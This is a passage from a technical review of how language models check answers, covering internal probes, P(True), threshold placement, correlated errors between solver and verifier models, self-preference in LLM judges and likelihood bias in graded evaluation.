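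The experiments suggest that a model judges its finished answer with a further computation, whose result can differ from the probabilities that produced the answer. This signal is only partly separate, because the model solves and verifies with the same weights and so draws on the same knowledge, and a false belief can affect both. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a 2026 paper, gives some indirect support for this partial separation. Training a small model to solve problems barely improved its ability to find and correct errors, while training it to verify solutions improved that ability a lot.

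A model can also detect an error without being able to correct it. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma for a second answer, it changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the changed answers were correct. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### Replications and substituted answers

Qwen 2.5 7B was less lenient than Gemma, accepting 95% of its own correct answers and 50% of its own wrong ones. The probe at the line break predicted Qwen's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.96 overall and 0.92 among wrong answers. As with Gemma, patching the line break restored much of the lost error detection.

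The second replication used Gemma on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma accepted nearly all its answers on the other two labels, so the analysis covers only the 3,395 neutral items. It accepted 55% of its correct answers on these items and 34% of its wrong ones. Likelihood had almost no relation to the verdict. Stated confidence predicted it only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.57 among wrong answers, but the probe still reached 0.81, so the internal signal carried over to this second task better than stated confidence did.

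Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could reject wrong answers it had not written. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, GPT-4o supplied a plausible wrong answer, a clearly wrong answer on the same topic and an unrelated one. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

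All three kinds of substitute appeared with the same questions, so the fall from 31% to 2% is good evidence that detection improves as an answer becomes less plausible. The step from 59% to 31% is harder to interpret. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while the substitutes also appeared with questions it had answered correctly. It may have rejected many of them because it could produce the right answer. Comparing errors from several models on the same questions is a better test of whether a verifier is biased towards its own errors, and *Verification Mirage* found this bias in all six of its verifiers.

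### What greedy, short answers leave out

Rereading the probabilities would help most when a model has written an answer it gave a low probability, which rarely happens with greedy decoding. A model that samples at random may write an answer with probability 0.05 when another has probability 0.6, and a check that only reread the probabilities could catch this. Greedy decoding also narrows the range of likelihoods, which makes it harder to predict anything from them. The AUROC of 0.48 therefore applies to a model's own greedily decoded answers, and likelihood may matter more for sampled answers or for text by another model.

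A short answer contains no reasoning for the verifier to reread. In a worked solution, the verifier might find an algebra mistake, or it might accept a wrong result because the argument is fluent. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that showing a judge the reasoning changed how often it accepted answers, and the pattern was similar when the model judged its own answer. The study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues included one model that reasons at length, Magistral Small, but again tested it on trivia. The line break after the answer still carried the confidence signal, but information about confidence was also spread over the reasoning, so disrupting the line break alone had little visible effect.

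In simple two-choice tasks, an answer's probabilities can carry more information about whether it is correct than the trivia results suggest. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which of two patches in an image had higher contrast. They varied irrelevant details of the images but kept the difficulty the same, and Qwen 2.5 7B was right more often when the gap between its two options' scores was larger. The signal may be so clean because, with two fixed options, different wordings of an answer don't compete for probability. The study compares the scores with correctness, not with the model's later verdict, so it doesn't show that a model uses the scores when it checks its answer.

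### Ranking answers from the inside

If a model evaluates answers by a signal separate from likelihood, that signal might rank them better. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, who wrote a book or which label represents a musician.

For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. Another model marked each answer as correct or wrong. The researchers then paired correct and wrong answers to the same question and measured K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They computed K for the likelihood, the length-normalised likelihood, P(True) and a probe on the model's activations.

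The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, each with one correct answer and one wrong answer that the model had also produced. If the training set had included questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question, which would not help choose among answers to the same question.

P(True) beat both versions of likelihood for every model and every type of question. The probe beat P(True) every time, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

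| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood (as a probability) | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

K is 3/8 for likelihood, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet it gave that answer a P(True) of 0.98. For 7.2% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

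The practical gain was smaller. Greedy answers were correct 21.2% of the time, the most likely sampled answers 22.3%, and the answers the probe selected 23.7%. The probe can't select a correct answer that the model never generates. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

The comparison slightly favours the probe over P(True), because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers and P(True) used none. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score outperforming every score based on output probabilities, but they could test only a few output-based scores. A better prompt or a few worked examples might have narrowed the gap between P(True) and the probe.

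An extra check does not always beat likelihood. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with a confidence score based on length-normalised likelihood. On difficult science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised that model's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67, and it lowered the AUROC for two other models. This may be because a model that has learned a misconception both writes it and accepts it, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

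### A good ranking with a bad threshold

In the Volvo table, the probe ranks both correct answers highest but scores every answer below 0.5, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all. A verifier can also rank solutions perfectly and still accept the wrong ones. If it gives three correct solutions scores of 9, 8 and 7 and three wrong ones scores of 6, 5 and 4, its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of zero it accepts all six.

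Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real case almost this extreme in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They showed models premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered Yes every time. Yet its verifier score ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The scores were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the invalid conclusions all scored above the threshold.

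| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of written verdicts | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of verifier score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Villuri and colleagues always fitted the threshold, a single number, on different proof structures from those they tested. For the smallest model, setting the threshold at the median score worked equally well because half the conclusions were valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, moving the average score to almost exactly zero and raising accuracy to 82%, while the AUROC hardly changed. The 8B model had a different problem, because 113 of its replies contained neither Yes nor No.

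Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already in the output scores but is missed because the threshold is badly placed. This explains why a probe can look so much better than a model's written verdicts, but not the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared the probe with P(True), which is an output score.

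The two studies therefore disagree about how much a probe adds to the output scores. This may be partly because the logic problems contain everything needed to reach the verdict, while the trivia questions require the model to recall an obscure fact. Villuri and colleagues also found a larger gap when the smallest model had to follow two or three moves on a grid, a task it could only partly do. The verifier score had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. On longer paths, both were close to chance. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and their tasks were synthetic, so it is unclear how small the gap is for larger models or non-synthetic tasks.

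A very lenient threshold also explains part of Gemma's behaviour on TriviaQA, where its d′ over the full set was 1.67, far from zero. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two averages would accept about 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The accuracy of accepted answers would rise from 82% to 92%, but Gemma would reject one correct answer in five. Slightly fewer of its verdicts would be right overall, because three quarters of its answers are correct to begin with.

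Finding a good threshold requires labelled examples or a known share of correct solutions, and the threshold may not work for another prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, Villuri and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the scores moved away from zero in either direction. A threshold fitted to one wording did much worse on another when their average scores were very different. With arbitrary labels such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, the 4B model's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, meaning that it ranked the incorrect solution above the correct one in nearly every pair, which no threshold can correct.

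Some models' scores leave little room to adjust a threshold. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses log-odds because probabilities near 1 are hard to tell apart, but it did not fit a threshold for its Gemma and Llama verifiers because almost all their scores were extreme. Asking a model in the prompt to apply a stricter standard may not work either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct and the minimum probability at which the model should give it. Raising that minimum barely changed what the models did.

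## Why verifiers accept familiar errors

In the trivia experiments, a model checked its own short answers. Evaluators often need to judge a worked solution instead, which may come from any model. Lu and colleagues tested many combinations of solver and verifier, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three of their nine datasets are generated puzzles: Sudoku, multiplying 4×4 matrices, and 3SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The other six cover mathematics, science, common sense and social science.

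The study compares a model checking its own solutions, a model checking solutions from others in its family (such as one Qwen3 model checking another), and a model checking solutions from other families. Some of the cross-family pairs are still related. The study's DeepSeek family consists of Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, yet pairing one of these with a Qwen2.5 model counts as cross-family.

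### What checking adds

Write a for the solver's accuracy, t for the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and f for its false acceptance rate. Then

verifier gain = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a.

The fraction is the accuracy of the accepted solutions. Lu and colleagues use the verifier gain to predict how much a solver would improve if it kept writing solutions until the verifier accepted one. They tested this on 144 pairs of smaller models, allowing ten attempts per problem and keeping the last one if the verifier accepted none. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

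Verifier gain can overstate how much resampling rejected solutions will improve accuracy. Suppose half the problems are easy, and on these the solver is always right and the verifier always accepts. On the other half, the solver is always wrong and the verifier accepts one solution in five. The accepted solutions are then 83% correct, a verifier gain of 33 percentage points. But accuracy stays at 50% after resampling, because the solver never writes a correct solution to a hard problem. Verifier gain partly measures how well the verifier tells hard problems from easy ones, which is useful only to an evaluator who can leave some problems unanswered.

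Models gained the least from checking their own solutions, a little more from checking those of other models in their family, and the most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions that came from themselves or from models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Similarly, training Qwen models to reason raised their false acceptance rate on their own solutions and made them more useful as verifiers of other families.

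Part of this effect may come from models checking their work as they write, rather than from familiarity. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already reread its work and corrected what it could, the remaining errors are mostly ones it can't detect, so a second check by the same model will add little.

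### How familiar a solver's text is to a verifier

To measure familiarity directly, Lu and colleagues paired 12 models, giving 24 solver–verifier pairs within model families and 108 across them. They first compared the meaning of each pair's solutions, using numerical representations of the text. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. But the models' strength could also explain this result, because two strong models will both solve most problems and so write similar solutions, and a strong solver's errors may be hard for any verifier to catch.

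An appendix repeats the analysis with likelihood:

1. For each pair, take the average log-probability per token that the verifier gives to the solver's solutions.
2. For each solver, average this figure over all the verifiers.
3. Subtract the solver's average from each of its pairs.

The subtraction is necessary because some text is easy for every model to predict. Most verifiers gave Llama 3's short, conventional solutions a higher likelihood than DeepSeek's long ones, which often backtrack. Here is an invented example, with the result of the subtraction in brackets:

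| Verifier | Solver with short solutions | Solver with long solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.4 (+0.2) | −0.9 (+0.1) |
| B | −0.6 (0.0) | −0.7 (+0.3) |
| C | −0.8 (−0.2) | −1.4 (−0.4) |
| Average | −0.6 | −1.0 |

Verifier B gives the short solutions a higher likelihood than the long ones, but it predicts the long ones unusually well compared with the other verifiers. Lu and colleagues wanted to measure this kind of familiarity.

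They then fitted straight lines to the pairs, with these slopes:

| | Within families | Across families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance rate | +0.24 | +0.46 |
| Verifier gain | +0.04 | −0.18 |

If the rates run from 0 to 1, a cross-family pair with a corrected likelihood 0.1 higher has a false acceptance rate about 4.6 points higher and a verifier gain about 1.8 points lower. Within families, false acceptance also rises, but the gain hardly changes. That can happen if the verifier also accepts more correct solutions. For example, with a solver that is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 0.18, and so does a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 39% of wrong ones.

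The subtraction gives every solver an average near zero, so differences in solver strength can't explain much of the slope, but differences between verifiers still can. Verifier C in the example is below average for both solvers, perhaps because it is a weaker language model. If models that predict all text well also tend to be lenient verifiers, the slope would be positive even if familiarity with a particular solver had no effect. Subtracting each verifier's average as well would test this.

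Each point also represents a pair of models, and its likelihood is an average over all of the solver's solutions, right and wrong. The slopes therefore don't show that a verifier accepts the likelier of two wrong solutions to the same problem.

### Three possible mechanisms

There are at least three ways in which a verifier could come to accept errors like its own.

A verifier may check a solution by re-solving the problem and comparing answers. If it makes the same mistake as the solver, the answers match and it accepts the incorrect solution.

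A verifier may read the solution step by step but make the same mistake as the solver, such as treating a theorem as true without one of its conditions. It then judges the wrong step to be correct, whether or not it works out its own answer.

The verifier may instead favour familiar wording. Likelihood itself then affects the verdict, and the verifier is more likely to accept text it could have written.

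The mechanisms make different predictions about what happens when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Re-solving | Shared belief | Familiar wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the solution but keep its error | No effect | No effect | Acceptance changes |
| Keep the wording but replace the error with one the verifier wouldn't make | Acceptance falls | Acceptance falls | Little effect |
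| Tell the verifier the fact that the solution gets wrong | Little effect if the error is a slip in calculation | Acceptance falls | Little effect |

Re-solving and shared belief are hard to separate, since a model with a false belief will usually use it when solving the problem. One way to tell them apart is to have the verifier solve the problem many times with the solution hidden. An arithmetic slip should appear in only some attempts, while a false belief should appear in nearly all. The cleanest experiment would combine the first two rows of the table, using several wordings of each error and several errors in each wording, all for the same problem.

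### Hard problems and strong solvers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all models. Verifiers then judged eight solutions per problem from each solver, half of them correct where possible.

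Verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. In the cases that Zhou, Xu and colleagues read, the increase in false rejections was partly because verifiers often wrote their own solution for comparison, and that solution was more often wrong on hard problems. Another model, used to look for such mistakes, found them in 39.1% of the written checks that falsely rejected solutions to hard problems. The cause of most of these false rejections is still unknown.

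A verifier that checks solutions only by solving the problem again and comparing answers accepts a correct solution with probability p, its chance of solving the problem. It accepts a wrong solution with probability (1 − p) × m, where m is the chance that its answer matches the solver's wrong answer when it also fails. If m is 0.2, moving from an easy problem (p = 0.9) to a hard one (p = 0.3) lowers acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 30% but raises acceptance of wrong ones only from 2% to 14%. So it makes sense that difficulty mainly affects whether verifiers accept correct solutions.

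Verifiers probably accept too many wrong solutions for the cause to be only that they re-solve the problem, make the same mistake and see that the answers match. On mathematics problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. For re-solving alone to explain the 17%, Qwen2.5-72B would have to make the same mistake as Qwen3-32B about 83% of the time. On problems with open-ended answers, I find that implausible unless the two models share very strong habits. Even then, the verifier is probably following the given argument and failing to find the flaw.

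The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which may exaggerate the contrast, but nearly all the verifiers missed more errors from stronger solvers.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that weak and strong solvers make different kinds of errors. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, and a separate model found fewer of these in stronger solvers' work. A strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so every later line fits the one before. Errors like this are hard for any verifier to catch, even one that differs from the solver, and a language model would probably also assign the solution a high likelihood.

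### Errors that models share and errors that they repeat

The rate of false acceptances from re-solving depends on m, the chance that two models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) estimated m in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for pairs of accurate models from different companies.

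Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the figures, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Still, a high m can make re-solving worse than guessing. If m is 0.6 and the verifier solves only 20% of the problems, it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 48% of wrong ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers did worse than chance on hard multiple-choice problems in natural-language reasoning.

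Kim and colleagues also simulated a judge that marks other models using its own answers as the key. This tests re-solving alone, because the wording of a solution cannot affect its mark. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, so a bias towards related models can arise without any preference for familiar text.

When a model makes the same mistake every time, having it solve the problem again is less likely to correct it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They compared these errors with inconsistent ones on trivia and science questions. The table gives AUROCs for telling errors from correct answers, averaged here over four models and the two datasets.

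| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the solver's activations | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Likelihood is nearly useless for detecting self-consistent errors, as one would expect when the model gives almost all its probability to the wrong answer. P(True) also does worse on these errors but is still somewhat useful, so it can be low even for an answer that the model gives every time. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

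These errors look more like false beliefs than slips, though Tan and colleagues leave their cause open. Many are not shared between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This doesn't contradict the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of a set that also includes questions the larger model got right.

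A second model often helps, but it doesn't need to come from another family. For self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825 in detecting that model's errors, while probes on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.874 and 0.869. The second model's size seems to have mattered more than its family.

### Six verifiers and their own wrong answers

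*Verification Mirage* compares verdicts on individual wrong answers, whereas Lu and colleagues compared averages over pairs of models. It uses six models that can read medical images and have up to 8 billion parameters. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To find out whether the models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, the researchers had each one judge the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers to 4,646 questions.

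Their statistical model accounts for differences in how lenient verifiers are, how convincing solvers' errors are, and how hard questions are to judge. After these adjustments, all six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a verifier would accept another model's error 60% of the time, it would accept its own 78% of the time at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

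Part of verifiers' tendency to accept their own errors is a general preference for their own answers. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, verifiers accepted their own correct answers about 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' correct answers. For wrong answers, the difference was 17.6 points. The extra 7.1 points came largely from one model, Gemma 4. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, four of the six verifiers showed no extra preference for their own errors. All three mechanisms could also produce a preference for a model's own correct answers, so this test can't distinguish between them.

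When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. In a second analysis, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error and only 8.3% were correct. Familiar wording can't explain the repeated errors, because the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

An ordinary check catches some errors that the model would repeat if it solved the problem again, so the verdicts may not come from re-solving. The models accepted just over 70% of wrong answers in an ordinary check, and about 90% when the researchers replaced the verdict with a comparison between the answer and a fresh one. However, many verdicts barely depended on the image. After the researchers swapped it for a similar one, 66.4% of false acceptances and 70.4% of correct ones remained. The similar image may often have shown the same condition, but these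 verdicts could also rest on how plausible the answer sounds.

The researchers also tried telling the verifier the fact that decided the answer, as in the last row of the table of predictions. They asked about the position of a marked region in 40 images, for example whether its centre was left or right of the middle. The verifier gave a correct verdict in 48.25% of attempts with no coordinate supplied, 57.25% with the relevant coordinate (horizontal for left-or-right questions, vertical for up-or-down ones), and 44.25% with the irrelevant one. Missing information was part of the problem, but the verdict was often wrong or unreadable even when the prompt contained the information needed.

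Checking the disputed detail worked better than simply answering again. In MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer and turns the disagreement into a neutral question about the image. It then answers that question without seeing either answer, and decides which of the two its observation supports. MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate to 39.5%. It also raised the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected from about 55.5% to 61.2%, so it did more than reject everything. The models were still poor verifiers.

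### Wrong answers to the same question

Another test looks at one error at a time, using a judge that compares two solutions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) first had a judge compare its own wrong or inferior answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. If the judge picks the other model's error just as often, it has no special preference for its own.

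Across 16 models and nine datasets, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, 6.5 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance, 6.5 points higher than for other models' wrong answers.

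Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the effect to judges being unreliable on questions they can't answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on problems they solved badly, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduced this. But using another model's answers as the baseline also removes the effect of shared beliefs. On a multiple-choice question, the other model often picks the same wrong option, and a judge that believes in that option will vote for it whoever wrote the answer. The comparison therefore captures only the effect of the judge's own wording and of any errors that only it makes.

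*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of wording from the effect of belief. On reading-comprehension questions, five judges compared their own wrong answers with correct answers from other models. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judges choose the correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality in the edited answers can't explain most of the change.

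Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both answers were in a familiar style. The preference for the wrong answer rose, whereas it should have fallen further if only wording mattered. They conclude that the judge was now choosing the answer it agreed with, but a judge that disagrees with an answer may also paraphrase it less convincingly. In a last test, they paired the correct option with reasoning written by the judge, and the judge's own wrong option with reasoning written by its competitor. The three stronger judges became more inclined to choose the correct option, so both wording and belief seem to matter.

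None of these experiments measured how much the edits changed the likelihood. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of preferences between model families, did measure the likelihood of responses under the judge. Text from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token and other text −1.38, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. Adding likelihood to a statistical model that already included quality, style and length reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%. This reduction doesn't show that wording causes the preference, because text that expresses a belief the judge shares is also likely under the judge.

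### Why short answers gave a different result

Kumaran and colleagues found that likelihood weakly predicted a model's verdicts on its own trivia answers overall, but did about as well as chance on the wrong answers alone. This is compatible with the slopes that Lu and colleagues found, because the two studies compare different things.

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of the wrong solutions from one solver and 50% of those from another. It assigns the first solver's text an average log-likelihood of −0.5 per token and the second's −0.9. Within each solver's work, likelihood is unrelated to the verdict. False acceptance would then rise with likelihood when the two solvers are compared, but not when wrong solutions from the same solver are compared. The trivia experiment had only one solver, the verifier itself, so it could not show any difference between the verifier's own text and other models'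 text.

The task also differs. A trivia answer of one to three tokens is too short to show much style, while a worked solution has a method, a layout and hundreds of words that may resemble the verifier's own. But length can't be the whole explanation, because all six verifiers favoured their own errors on questions about medical images, where answers are often short too. The source of the answer may therefore matter more than its length.

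Testing whether likelihood matters for single worked solutions would require collecting many wrong solutions to each problem from several solvers, computing each one's likelihood under the verifier, and comparing the accepted and rejected solutions to the same problem. Grouping the solutions by final answer would show how much of any remaining link between likelihood and acceptance comes from shared mistakes.

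## Likelihood bias in graded and pairwise judging

When a judge grades a summary or a chat reply, human ratings usually take the place of an answer key. If people give a summary 3 out of 5 and the judge gives it 5, researchers treat the two extra points as the judge's error.

Text that a language model scores as likely is often clearer and more fluent, and people prefer it too, so a correlation between likelihood and a judge's grades does not by itself show bias. The judge is biased only if its grades depend on likelihood more than people's ratings do. Human ratings are noisy. In *Who Judges Matters*, two trained annotators compared 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs.

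### Grades compared with human ratings

Ohi and colleagues measured likelihood bias in four steps:

1. Compute the likelihood score of each text, given the task and the input.
2. Take the judge's grade as the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.
3. Rescale the judge's grades and the human ratings to the same mean and range, then subtract the human rating from the judge's grade.
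4. Compute the rank correlation between this difference and the likelihood score.

A high positive correlation means a strong likelihood bias. On data-to-text, where a system turns structured facts into English sentences, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For relevance alone it was 0.43 and 0.28, and for fluency 0.26 and 0.20. The lower correlation for fluency makes sense because likelihood is a reasonable sign of fluency, so people's fluency ratings should rise with it too. Relevance also depends on the input, so a fluent sentence about the wrong facts should get a low relevance rating.

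The likelihoods for GPT-3.5 came from Llama 2 13B, so GPT-3.5's figure shows only that it overrates text to which Llama 2 13B assigns a high likelihood. Its bias measured with its own likelihoods could be larger or smaller, so the two models' figures aren't really comparable.

Ohi and colleagues also used the summed log-probability, which falls with every extra token. An input with many facts needs a long description, and a judge may mark long descriptions down for reasons unrelated to their wording, which would look like likelihood bias.

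The rescaling causes another problem, because two sets of grades can have the same mean and range but different spreads. Suppose people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge grades them 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and likelihood rises in the same order. The judge's grades depend only on the human ratings, but the differences between the two (0, −1, 0, 1 and 0) have a rank correlation of 0.45 with likelihood. Comparing only texts with the same human rating would avoid this.

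Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's grades for news summaries. They computed perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 8.15 for those it rated 2. For summaries that human experts rated 5 and 2, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80.

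Part of that contrast may again come from how the graders use the scale. A judge that gives fewer 5s than people do will keep them for the clearest cases, which probably also have the lowest perplexity.

GPT-4's coherence grades also varied with the perplexity of the original article, which averaged 6.51 for summaries rated 5 and 8.32 for those rated 2. In the experts' ratings, this difference almost disappeared. The dataset has 16 summaries of each article, so the wording of a summary can't explain this result. Some articles may be harder for GPT-4 to follow, much as some questions are harder for a solver. Comparing summaries of the same article would remove the effect of article difficulty.

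### Showing the judge its typical mistakes

Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompts. They replaced the eight randomly chosen graded examples in each prompt with texts on which the judge had been most biased, together with human ratings of those texts.

They found these texts by rescaling the likelihood score and the judge's error to average zero and range from −1 to 1, adding the two, and taking the absolute value. The result is high for likely texts that the judge overrates and unlikely texts that the judge underrates. The table shows the correlation between likelihood and the judge's error with each kind of example.

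| Task and criterion | GPT-3.5, random | GPT-3.5, most biased | Llama 2 13B, random | Llama 2 13B, most biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-to-text, relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Data-to-text, data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Data-to-text, correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Data-to-text, text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data-to-text, fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
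| Data-to-text, all criteria | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Grammar correction, all criteria | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

On data-to-text, the new examples removed nearly all of Llama's overall bias but only a sixth of GPT-3.5's. On grammar correction, both models improved only slightly.

Llama graded the text "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", about a company called MotorSport Vision. The text ranked 541st in likelihood out of 568 test texts. People gave it 85 out of 100, while Llama gave it 2.46 out of 5 with random examples and 4.32 with the new examples.

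The judges' agreement with people also improved. On data-to-text, the correlation between GPT-3.5's grades and the human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. For fluency it rose from 0.41 to 0.55, even though the measured likelihood bias got slightly worse. The new examples may therefore have helped partly by showing the judge how people use the scale, apart from any effect on likelihood bias.

### Familiarity as an explanation for self-preference

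Wataoka and colleagues used likelihood to explain why judges favour their own answers. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. They measured self-preference as how much more often a judge agreed with people when they preferred the judge's own reply than when they preferred the other reply.

GPT-4 chose the same reply as people in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred GPT-4's own reply, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other reply. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges.

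An unbiased judge can score just as high on this measure if its own replies are usually better. Suppose a model's reply is better in 95% of pairs, people pick the better reply 90% of the time, and the judge always picks the better one. People then prefer the model's reply in 86% of pairs, and the judge agrees with 99% of those choices. In the other 14%, most of the human choices are mistakes, so the judge agrees with only 32% of them. Its self-preference score is therefore 0.67. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of its pairs, so some of its score of 0.52 may have arisen this way.

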